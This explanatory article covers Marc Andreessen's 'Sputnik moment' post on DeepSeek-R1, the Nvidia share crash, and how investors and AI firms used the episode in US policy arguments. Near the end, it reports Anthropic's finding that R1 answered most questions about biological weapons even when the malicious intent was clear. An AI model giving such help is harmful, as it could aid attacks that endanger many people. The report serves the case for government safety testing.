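# Marc Andreessen's "Sputnik Moment" Post on DeepSeek-R1 and the Tech-Investor Reaction

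## Andreessen's post and what a "Sputnik moment" means

On Sunday 26 January 2025, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on X that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released its DeepSeek-R1 model six days earlier. Sputnik was the satellite with which the Soviet Union beat the United States into orbit in 1957. The day after Andreessen's post, Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Over the following weeks, investors and technology executives used the episode to argue that the United States should build AI faster. A similar debate broke out in July 2026, when another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model.

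Andreessen became known in the 1990s for co-creating Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founding Netscape. He later founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, with Ben Horowitz. Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, listed Databricks, Mistral and Black Forest Labs among the firm's holdings, all prominent in openly published AI. A former a16z partner, Sriram Krishnan, had just become President Trump's senior policy adviser on AI. Andreessen therefore had a financial interest in open models when he praised one. His firm had also said more than once that the real worry about AI was losing to China.

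In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policy was the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups. They were concerned about regulatory capture, in which a large company uses politics to help create rules that protect its position and keep newcomers out. The usual result, they wrote, is a monopoly or cartel enforced by the government, followed by stagnation. They considered American technological supremacy as important as any other political issue, gave startups the leading role in it, and promised to support or oppose politicians of either party based solely on how they treated startups. By this reasoning, a rule that holds back AI startups also weakens the country. A strong Chinese rival makes that conclusion far more urgent, though the conclusion doesn't depend on China.

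### What DeepSeek released, and why it surprised Americans

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained it to do this mainly by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward, with few worked examples from people. In its release notice of 20 January, DeepSeek (2025) said R1 matched o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI, in mathematics, programming and reasoning.

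OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers and sold access to it, whereas DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, adapt it or build a product on it, and DeepSeek's licence permitted all of this, including commercial use. This is called an open-weights release. Many people, including Andreessen, call it "open source", although DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Because the weights are public, an American company can run R1 in an American data centre without sending anything to China, and nobody can withdraw the model.

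American export controls limit the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. The reasoning was that a country short of compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, would fall behind in AI. Hetzner (2025) explained in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* that Nvidia could sell Chinese customers only a weakened version of its best products. The Biden administration had announced further limits that same January.

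For that reason, a strong Chinese model was bigger news than a strong Californian one would have been. Goldman and Egan (2025), in *A shocking Chinese AI advancement called DeepSeek is sending US stocks plunging*, found the result even more startling because Washington had spent years restricting China's supply of chips. In the week of the release, Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company Alphabet, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "we're probably a year-plus ahead in models", though she added that the outcome was not a foregone conclusion (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley's Assumptions About AI Costs*, 2025). Aravind Srinivas, the founder of the AI company Perplexity, described a cruder assumption to CNBC, the myth that the Chinese are only good at copying. DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer had set up in 2023, was also little known.

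The surprise took a week to spread. DeepSeek's phone app had been available since 10 January and ran on an older model, V3, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration and at first drew limited attention, AFP (2025) reported. The app then passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Tech Edition's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT as the No. 1 app on the App Store* dates this to Sunday 26 January and Reuters to the Monday, so Andreessen wrote his six-word post either on the day the app reached the top or the day before. He was commenting on the model, and he posted before the American stock market opened on Monday and share prices crashed.

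### October 1957 and the American response

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), an essay a16z published five days after Andreessen's post, recalls that the satellite weighed 184 pounds and did little except beep over the radio. The rocket mattered more than the beeping, because a rocket that could lift a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. In November the Soviets launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog on board. In December the rocket in the first American attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the launch pad.

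The US government responded within a year. In February 1958, the Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, today DARPA) to fund ambitious research and prevent another such surprise. In September, President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. NASA, a civilian space agency founded by Congress, opened in October. Rampell calls the effort an expensive crash programme and traces it through to the 1969 Moon landing, which the Soviets never matched.

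From this history comes the general expression. A Sputnik moment is an event that convinces a country that a rival has caught up or moved ahead in technology, and that it must respond. Whoever uses the phrase can be making up to three claims:

- a rival has shown an ability that few people expected of it;
- one's own lead is in doubt;
- a national effort should follow.

The claims are often made together, but they need different evidence. R1's ability was easy to establish, because anyone could download the model and try it. Whether the American lead was in doubt is harder to judge. R1 matched a model that OpenAI had released some months before, but the lead also depended on what American companies had not yet released and how fast each side was moving. No test of a model can show that a national effort is needed, or what kind. Someone who grants that China has nearly caught up may want public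 money for research, fewer rules for American companies, tighter export controls, or even an agreement with Beijing.

Andreessen did not say which of these he meant, and journalists interpreted the phrase differently. Hetzner took R1 to suggest that China had caught up and might be about to pull ahead. Reason's *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) explained the analogy as a threat to American dominance on the scale of the space race, but also included people who doubted it. One of them, Andrew Mayne, formerly of OpenAI, preferred "a Buran moment", after the Soviet imitation of the space shuttle. TechCrunch's reporter explained Sputnik by its effect on American policy, an interpretation that includes the call for a national effort.

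### The "gift to the world" and what Andreessen wanted

On Friday 24 January, two days before the Sputnik line, Andreessen wrote about R1 in a quite different tone. He called it "one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs I've ever seen" and, because of its open release, "a profound gift to the world". The post ended with robot and saluting-face emoji. The Washington Post's *China's DeepSeek AI App Sends U.S. Tech Stocks Reeling* (2025) quoted both phrases, and Yicai's *Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek's Open-Source LLM Gets High Praise in Silicon Valley* gives the date.

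The two posts are somewhat at odds. The Soviet Union kept its rocket design secret, while DeepSeek gave away its model and published a technical paper on how it was built. Kowatek's *Tech leaders respond to the rapid rise of DeepSeek* reproduces a post in which Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told people who saw China overtaking the United States that they were "reading this wrong", and that open models were overtaking proprietary ones. Andreessen's Friday post fits LeCun's view fairly well. His Sunday post is only six words long and could be a warning about China, further praise for R1 as the launch that opens a new age, or both.

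Andreessen's later interviews help explain the post, but he gave them after the crash, when DeepSeek had become a political subject. They are better evidence of how he used the episode than of what he was thinking that Sunday.

The earliest of them is Invest Like The Best's *The Battle For Tech Supremacy*, a podcast episode from early 2025. In the abridged version that MD published, Andreessen first played down doubts about the American lead. He said the United States was still the scientific leader and most of the ideas in R1 came from American and European research going back to the 1940s. DeepSeek's achievement was to apply them very well and then publish the result, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their work closed. He liked the open release because many people wanted to restrict and control AI, from those who worry about its risks to the European Union and the British, and he thought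 it all but guaranteed that they would fail.

This argument is different from the one about a race with China. If R1 puts AI beyond the reach of regulators, it does so whether or not any rival is ahead, and an American release would have had the same effect. The argument also addresses only part of the case for regulation. A government can't recall a model once its weights are published, but it can still set conditions on the next model a company trains or on the products companies sell.

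In the same interview, he asked for as much competition as possible. He wanted the large laboratories to grow as fast as they could, provided the government gave them no subsidies or special treatment, and he wanted startups and open models to compete with them. He also thought open models were necessary because without them a few companies would own systems that nobody else could inspect, and university researchers would have nothing to study or teach with. He acknowledged that this position suited him as an investor, since an investor can back a hundred companies with contradictory plans, while a founder has to choose one plan.

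When the host pressed him on whether the national interest should ever override competition, Andreessen gave a more qualified answer. He said export controls did hinder China and might be worth having, but had also given Chinese engineers a strong incentive to do more with cheaper chips. He expected large American companies to ask the government for protection against Chinese and open models whether or not the country would benefit, the same kind of regulatory capture that *The Little Tech Agenda* describes. He did express alarm about China over copyright, saying the United States might lose the race if its courts or lawmakers barred companies from training on books while Chinese companies used them freely.

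By the spring, Andreessen's alarm had become more prominent. In May 2025, a16z posted a conversation he had recorded with the technology show TBPN in front of the firm's investors. According to bigdegenenergy's *Marc Andreessen* (2025), a machine-made digest with quotations, he told them that Chinese benchmarks test models on Marxism and that DeepSeek gets full marks. He then asked them to compare a world that runs entirely on an American open model with one where everyone, including the United States, runs on Chinese software, and he called the choice "very straightforward". He was objecting to the values in a Chinese model and to dependence on it, and both objections would apply even if the model were no better than its American competitors. The open release he had welcomed in January makes the problem worse, since a free model spreads faster than an expensive one.

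Andreessen still held both views a year later. In a February 2026 a16z podcast, which StationLM's *Marc Andreessen* (2026) transcribes, he described a two-country race that would leave the world running on either American or Chinese AI, and said it was very important which. But he also said open models might win outright and leave neither country in control, much as Linux, the free operating system, had wiped out its commercial rivals' profits in the 1990s to everyone else's benefit. He gave DeepSeek's founder "enormous credit" and thought the model had surprised the Chinese establishment as much as the American one. He blamed half a century of regulation for America's slow productivity growth, but said he was "not saying rip up all the regulations".

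In the interviews, Andreessen seems to admire how DeepSeek released R1 and to be alarmed at the prospect of a world that depends on Chinese models. The response he wanted was very different from the one that followed Sputnik. In 1958 the federal government founded agencies and paid for laboratories and classrooms. Andreessen acknowledged that public money had funded much of the research behind today's models, but in 2025 he mainly wanted Washington to favour no company and stay out of the way.

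## The fall in Nvidia's shares and what investors were reacting to

US stock markets were closed on Sunday 26 January 2025, so investors worried about DeepSeek had to wait until Monday to sell. By Monday's close, Nvidia's shares had fallen 17% to $118.58, which cut the company's market value by $589 billion. This was then the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*, and more than double the previous record of about $279 billion, which Nvidia had set the September before. The loss was so large in dollars partly because Nvidia was already so valuable. Its shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. In percentage terms, Nvidia had had a worse day in March 2020.

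Shares in other companies that supply AI developers also fell. Broadcom, another chip designer, lost 17%, and Oracle, which rents out data centres, lost 14%. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that electricity companies fell too, with Constellation Energy down 20% and Vistra down more than a quarter by mid-afternoon.

Andreessen posted a day before the fall, but there is no evidence that his post caused it. McKenna quoted the post as a comment on DeepSeek's success, and the Bloomberg and NBC DFW reports explained the losses without mentioning it. Investors had other news to react to that weekend, including the DeepSeek app's rise up Apple's rankings and a widely repeated claim that the company had trained its model for less than $6 million.

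### Fear of China or fear of fewer chips

Journalists and analysts offered two explanations on the day. McKenna wrote that DeepSeek had undermined the perceived dominance of American technology companies, which had supported much of the optimism about shares in 2025. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, whom Bloomberg quoted, said a cheap model might disrupt a business that relied on expensive processors and vast computing power, and therefore on energy. Analysts at Cantor, another bank, also attributed the fall to "great angst as to the impact for compute demand", but they thought the angst was misplaced and recommended buying Nvidia.

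These explanations imply that different companies' shares should have fallen. If investors thought China was winning, they should have sold the American companies that develop AI and perhaps bought their Chinese rivals. If they thought AI would need fewer chips, they should have sold chipmakers and the companies that house or power chips. They would have had less reason to sell Meta or Amazon, which buy many chips and would be able to spend less on them.

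In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, measured price changes from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. Nvidia fell 17.0% and the SOX index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5%. Microsoft fell 2.1%, but Amazon rose 0.2% and Meta rose 1.9%.

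The share falls look much more like a fear about chips than about Chinese competition. The fall in electricity companies' shares is especially telling, because Vistra and Constellation don't compete with any Chinese laboratory, and their shares had soared on the expectation that data centres would need a great deal of power. A Chinese lead in models wouldn't obviously hurt Nvidia either, since DeepSeek had used its chips. However, Alphabet, which both develops AI and buys chips for it, fell 4.2%, while Alibaba and Tencent, two Chinese companies with their own AI laboratories, rose 2.9% and 1.4%. Some investors may therefore well have been thinking about Chinese competition.

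Taboga warns that his figures are unadjusted returns, not estimates of causal effects. A full event study would try to subtract what each share would have done anyway, which he does not attempt. Companies were also reporting quarterly results at the time, and he calls the exact boundaries of his window somewhat arbitrary. It is therefore impossible to say how much of Nvidia's 17% fall was due to R1. The pattern across companies is harder to attribute to unrelated news, which would have had to push down the shares of chipmakers and power companies on the same day but not those of Amazon and Meta.

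### What R1 cost, and what it cost to use

The claim of less than $6 million came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model from which it made R1. As Gregory Allen explained in testimony to the House science committee, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a weaker version made for the Chinese market, and priced each hour at $2, which gives $5.576 million. This estimates the cost of renting the chips for one training run. It excludes earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek used to settle on its design, and it does not measure what the company spent on staff and equipment.

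Turning V3 into R1 took a further stage of reinforcement learning, which cost about $294,000 in computing, according to a peer-reviewed account that Taboga cites. That account appeared in September 2025, so investors can't have been reacting to it in January. DeepSeek had published the V3 figure in late December, so they could have reacted to that a month earlier. The V3 figure was the cost of the model before DeepSeek trained it to reason, but McKenna reported it as the cost of a model that matched o1, and as 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on o1.

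Even allowing for these exclusions, the number was low. Taboga compares it with Stanford University's estimates of about $79 million for training GPT-4 and about $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. He also notes that most of DeepSeek's cost figures came from the company itself and that later analyses questioned them.

The price of using R1 was easier to verify because any customer could pay it. AI companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, the early version of o1, about 27 times as much. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o cost $10. R1 matched o1, and it clearly outperformed the general-purpose models on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, so its low price didn't reflect a much worse product.

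OpenAI may have been taking a large profit on each token and DeepSeek a small one or none, so the gap in prices may have been wider than the gap in costs. But R1 was also cheap to run by design, because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at each step. Its weights were public, so other companies could sell access to it too, which tied the price to the cost of renting chips. An investor who assumed that the gap in prices reflected a gap in computing power would have concluded that the forecasts behind Nvidia's share price were far too high.

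### Amodei's calculation

Two days after the crash, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that AI had been getting cheaper for years and that V3 was roughly in line with that trend. As the head of an American competitor and an advocate of tighter export controls, he had an interest in the matter, but he also set out his arithmetic.

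He first estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year as developers find better methods and chips improve. The American models he had in mind, GPT-4o and his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. At that rate, a new model of the same quality should cost a quarter to a third as much to train.

He then allowed for V3 being a weaker model, by about a factor of two "on the scaling curve", which relates spending on training to a model's capability. An American developer could have spent half as much if it had settled for V3's quality. Four times two is eight, so a V3 that cost an eighth as much as the American models would be exactly on trend.

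DeepSeek's figure fits this fairly well. Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, and Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions to train, though he wouldn't give an exact number. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for much less money, but that the difference was far smaller than people were claiming. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

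The result depends heavily on which American model is compared with V3. Llama 3.1-405B came out in July 2024, less than six months before V3, and by Stanford's estimate it cost about thirty times as much. A fourfold yearly gain in efficiency can't account for that gap. The gap may be due more to inefficient training at Meta than to anything DeepSeek did, but investors who compared V3 with Llama had more reason to be surprised than those who compared it with Claude. The fourfold rate is also Amodei's guess. In a 2020 paper, his team estimated the gain from better algorithms alone at about 1.7 times a year, and he thought progress had sped up since.

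Amodei's estimate of a seven-to-ten-month lag applies to V3. R1 trailed its American counterpart, OpenAI's o1-preview, by less. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Amodei accepted that R1 got similar results four months later. He attributed this to how new it was to train models to reason by reinforcement learning. Nobody had yet spent much on it, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore reach similar results for a while, provided they started from a strong base model. He expected the biggest spenders to regain their lead once they put hundreds of millions of dollars into this stage.

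Amodei also doubted that DeepSeek had worked with few resources. According to reports he couldn't confirm, the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion, which he guessed was a half to a third of what a major American laboratory had. If so, R1 was evidence that a well-equipped Chinese company could use chips very efficiently, but only weak evidence that building frontier AI no longer required many of them. In a footnote, he called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

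### The Jevons effect and Nvidia's sales

He was baffled because he expected developers to spend their savings on better models. He argued that a company that learns to train a model for half the money usually keeps its budget and trains a more capable one, because better models are so valuable. This is an example of the Jevons effect, in which people use more of a resource overall when they learn to use it more efficiently. The effect is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines improved.

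The effect depends on how much demand grows. When each task needs a tenth of the computing power, total use rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. In January 2025 nobody could know whether demand for AI would grow that much, so investors who sold were making a coherent bet that it wouldn't.

Demand for AI computing did grow. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the quarter ending April 2026. In the latest quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. Usage grew even faster on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Its customers used about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 58 trillion a week in July 2026.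 The share of this traffic going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, but their usage still grew almost fortyfold. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and part of the increase must come from customers who moved there from elsewhere.

Anyone who sold Nvidia on 27 January expecting its chip sales to fall soon was therefore wrong, at least for the next 21 months. Taboga calls the rise in revenue an example of the Jevons paradox. This is plausible but harder to establish, because it requires showing that more efficient AI caused the rise. Meta had announced on the Friday before the crash that it would raise its spending on AI projects by about half, to as much as $65 billion, and OpenAI and its partners had just launched Stargate, a $100 billion data-centre venture. Much of the growth in chip sales was therefore already planned before most investors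 had heard of R1. Developers also moved to reasoning models and to agents that carry out long tasks, both of which use more tokens per task whatever the price.

Nvidia's revenue figures have themselves come into question. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining possible accounting issues at the company. The inquiry was at an early stage, with no finding of wrongdoing. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) reported that the shares closed at $125.53 after the news, their steepest one-day drop since the DeepSeek crash. That was only about 6% above their close on 27 January 2025, though quarterly revenue was more than two and a half times its spring 2025 level. The growth in sales counters the fear about demand for chips, but it didn't guarantee a lasting profit to everyone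 who bought the shares in the week of the crash.

### The comparison with Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and investors again had to decide what a strong Chinese model meant. K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Like R1, it was close to the best American models, and Moonshot had promised to publish the weights, but it lacked R1's large cost advantage. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens per answer that running the whole index on it cost only 29% less than running it on Sol.

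Taboga compares the price changes around the two releases, which comes close to separating the explanations for the January crash. Both releases showed that a Chinese company was near the frontier, but only R1 suggested that AI might need far less computing power.

| | DeepSeek-R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
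| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

The S&P 500 fell by the same amount both times, but the heaviest losses in July were at Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories that sell models much like Moonshot's. Taboga thinks K3 gave customers one more supplier at existing prices, which hurts companies that have little to sell except a model. Alibaba and Tencent barely moved, and he thinks their other businesses protected them. Alphabet and Meta did worse than in January 2025, as one would expect if investors were now worried about competition between models. Nvidia's loss was much smaller than in January 2025.

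This comparison supports the view that R1's low cost caused most of the fall in January 2025 and that its Chinese origin mattered less, but the comparison is rough. Semiconductor shares fell generally in the July window, and fighting between the United States and Iran resumed, so even Nvidia's 4.6% fall may have had little to do with K3. There are no January 2025 share prices for Zhipu or MiniMax, so it is impossible to tell whether investors would have sold them over R1 as well. By 2026 a Chinese model near the frontier was also no longer a surprise, which would have softened the reaction to K3 whatever its price. Still, if the arrival of a Chinese rival alone had been enough to cut Nvidia's share price by 17%, K3 should have lowered it more than it did. The $589 billion loss is better evidence that investors had bet heavily on chip sales than that they believed China had overtaken the United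 States.

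## How investors and executives used DeepSeek to argue for faster US development

Share prices fell mostly over concerns about chips, but the public argument then turned mostly to China. The Bangkok Post's *DeepSeek puts ‘red scare’ into Silicon Valley*, a report by the news agency AFP, described technology investors asking the Trump administration for help against Chinese rivals. Californian investors had usually kept quiet about politics before then. They agreed that the United States should stay ahead, but they wanted quite different things from Washington, and many had wanted them since before R1 came out.

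Some venture capitalists were more concerned with their own portfolios than with a national effort. In *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025), Aaron Jacobson of the venture firm NEA called R1 "a gut check relative to valuations" and thought it put OpenAI's lead in doubt. Michael Mignano of Lightspeed, which has invested in Anthropic, expected cheaper models to help startups that build products on them.

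### Fewer rules and more open models

In an essay published on 31 January, Alex Rampell of a16z called the Sputnik comparison "a bit imprecise" and thought it probably understated what had happened. He argued that a country that loses a rocket needs a year to build another, whereas software can reach every phone at once. He also saw the space race as mainly about weapons, while he expected AI to become "the brain layer for everything" and the source of most of what people read and learn. Whoever controls the models could then influence what people believe about events such as the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989.

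Rampell concluded that the United States should embrace open models and keep regulation light, rather than keep Chinese models out. He said President Biden's executive order on AI had tried to cap computing power, bar open models and protect the largest companies, and had "ended up just limiting America's lead". That overstates the order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and commissioned a study of open models but didn't ban them. American companies were now hurrying to copy an open Chinese model, though officials had feared that China would copy an American one. Rampell also argued that light regulation was America's main advantage, citing a collapse in the number of new startups in China from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024, the period in which High-Flyer set up DeepSeek.

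Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, argued against a patchwork of state AI laws in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025) on 4 February, recalling that in the space race "America's space policy was not set by Texas or California". Two days later, in the Marketplace interview *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), he said that "we're at a Sputnik moment right now with the release of DeepSeek" and that the country couldn't compete if companies had to follow different laws in different states. He argued that a large company can assign hundreds of lawyers to the problem, while a startup may not have any.

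Perault wanted Congress to take charge of any rules on how companies design and build models. States would keep enforcing their consumer protection, civil rights, criminal and antitrust laws against people who misuse AI. But he also opposed federal rules on development, calling them "a tax on math". In effect, he wanted Congress to take over the states' power to regulate development but use it very little. He also discussed a temporary moratorium on state AI laws, an idea from a bipartisan House task force that had reported in December 2024, before R1.

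In March, a16z responded to the White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote that R1 had shown how "failing to prioritize competitiveness" could slow American development and let other countries catch up. They gave no example of an American model that a rule had held back. They mostly made familiar requests for federal leadership, penalties for harmful uses, support for open models and a clear right to train on copyrighted works.

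They also asked for a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give startups and researchers compute, data and tools for testing models, which was closer to the US response to Sputnik in 1958. Their precedent was the federally funded supercomputing centre in Illinois where Andreessen had helped create Mosaic.

### Help with chips, energy and copyright

Google issued its own warning on 29 January, in the policy recommendations that accompanied its *AI and security* (2025). The company said America led in AI, "but our advantage may not last". Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, set out three priorities. TelecomTalk's *US Must Act Now to Protect AI Leadership and National Security* lists private-sector leadership in chips and infrastructure first, and the others were simpler regulation and stronger cybersecurity. Google did not mention DeepSeek, as the Bangkok Post acknowledged,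 so only the timing connects the warning to R1.

Of all the reactions to R1, OpenAI's was the clearest case of a company deciding to move faster. On 27 January, chief executive Sam Altman called R1 "impressive" and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025).

The company's requests to government came on 13 March, in a submission for the AI Action Plan by Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs. He wrote that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" but showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He asked for four main things:

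- **Federal pre-emption.** AI companies would volunteer information about their models to the federal government. In return, Congress would shield them from state laws on the security of the most advanced models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year.
- **Copyright.** The government would protect the right to train on copyrighted works. If Chinese developers could use everything and Americans could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
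- **Infrastructure.** Washington would help to finance data centres through tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees, speed up the building of power lines, and create zones with lighter environmental review.
- **Export controls.** China would remain cut off from advanced chips, while more friendly countries could buy them freely.

OpenAI therefore wanted fewer rules for itself and a more active government elsewhere. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* objected that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of it. Lehane's account largely supports this. He wrote that his proposals came from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, though the copyright proposal updated it. OpenAI had first published the Blueprint on 13 January, a week before R1. Google asked in its submission that developers not be held responsible when customers misuse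 their models.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told Joe Rogan on his podcast that China was "running at it super hard" and that "we should want the American model to win". He said this before DeepSeek released R1, although the Bangkok Post presented his remarks as part of the reaction to it. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg has turned on the elites, even his own* (2025) discussed the interview on 10 January, ten days before the release, and the Japan Times (2025) also dates the interview to early January. Zuckerberg must have been talking about an earlier DeepSeek model, presumably V3.

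Mark Zuckerberg responded to R1 in a call with investors on 29 January (Oreskovic, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg*). He expected the world to settle on an open-source standard and said that "for our own national advantage it's important that it's an American standard". Meta already published the weights of its Llama models, and he said the news had strengthened his belief in doing so. He kept the company's spending plans and thought it was "too early to really have a strong opinion" on whether DeepSeek's methods would reduce the need for data centres. In March, Meta asked the government not to put export controls on open models, arguing that Chinese companies would then set the world's standard. This is closer to a16z's position than to OpenAI's.

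### Amodei's case for export controls

Dario Amodei drew a different conclusion about what to restrict. He had called for tighter controls on chip sales to China a few weeks before R1, and many people now took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei argued on 29 January that they had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". His argument has five steps:

1. Developers spend what they save through efficiency on training better models, so the most advanced models keep getting more expensive.
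2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027.
3. Several American companies will have that many chips. China can't yet make enough good ones itself, so it will have them only if it can buy or smuggle them.
4. If China gets the chips, both countries will have such AI, and China may put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it does not, the United States and its allies will lead for a time, and they may be able to extend that lead by using AI to build better AI.
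5. Only well-enforced export controls can keep millions of chips out of China, so they will largely determine which of these happens.

R1 could have undermined this argument in two ways. First, if DeepSeek had needed hardly any chips, chip controls would matter less. Amodei answered with his cost calculation and the reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips. Second, if DeepSeek had got those chips despite the controls, the controls might be unenforceable. Amodei replied that many were legal when DeepSeek bought them. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023 and could still sell the weaker H20, which he wanted to ban. Any H100s must have been smuggled, but $100 billion of trade would be much harder to hide than $1 billion.

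The argument depends mostly on the second step. If a Chinese company could reach the same level of AI with tens of thousands of chips, the export controls would not stop it. Amodei answers that any method for getting more out of a small number of chips also helps the company with many more of them. That advantage protects an American lead but doesn't keep China from reaching a dangerous level of AI somewhat later.

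Amodei and a16z disagreed most clearly about whether the United States could contain AI. a16z's Rampell thought R1 had confirmed that Biden's "pro-containment" strategy was counterproductive, while Amodei thought containment was working and needed fewer loopholes. Andreessen attributed DeepSeek's efficiency to US export controls, which he thought had pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less. Amodei said the controls were not the main reason, since DeepSeek wasn't much shorter of chips than its American competitors.

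Open models sharpen the conflict. If an American company publishes its weights, Chinese developers get a finished model without needing the chips to train it, though they still need chips to run it widely and to train its successor. Amodei's essay doesn't discuss this, but it is hard to see how the United States could keep the exclusive lead he wanted if anyone could download its best models. The disagreement over chips alone is narrower, since Andreessen accepted that the controls might be worth having.

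None of these people asked American companies to slow down, but Anthropic did use R1 to argue for more government testing. In its March submission, which Platformer quotes, the company said R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was clear. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test powerful models quickly, whether foreign or American.

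### Doubts about DeepSeek and about the alarm

Two days before Andreessen's Sputnik post, Neal Khosla, who runs the health AI company Curai, called DeepSeek a "ccp state psyop" and "economic warfare to make american ai unprofitable". In his own post, which Hetzner reproduces, Khosla said without offering evidence that DeepSeek was faking its low costs to justify a low price and win customers away from American AI. His father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, was an early investor in OpenAI, which perhaps had the most to lose from a cheap competitor.

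Palmer Luckey, a Trump supporter who founded the defence company Anduril, accepted that DeepSeek was "legitimately impressive". But IBTimes UK's *Palmer Luckey Accuses DeepSeek Of Lying About AI Model Costs* reproduces a post of 28 January in which he wrote that "the $5M number is bogus". He accused the hedge fund behind DeepSeek of promoting the figure to discourage investment in American startups and to profit from bets against Nvidia's shares. The figure did leave out much of what DeepSeek had spent, but DeepSeek had said so in its technical report. Luckey's criticism of the journalists who repeated the number is therefore stronger than his charge of deliberate deception.

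Josh Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital had invested in OpenAI, criticised "pro America" technologists for "openly supporting" a Chinese model that he said was trained on the work of leading American ones, Schwartz and Garfinkle reported. He named nobody, though the description would fit Andreessen. Kushner was referring to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. OpenAI raised the same concern that week. If DeepSeek did rely on distillation, R1 is weaker evidence that a Chinese company could have led the field by itself, though the model was no less capable.

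These objections didn't lead to restraint. Khosla told people not to "take the bait", and Luckey worried that investment would slow. Rampell wanted the alarm to "light a fire" under government and business. He found the talk of a psyop unconvincing because China has so many excellent mathematicians.

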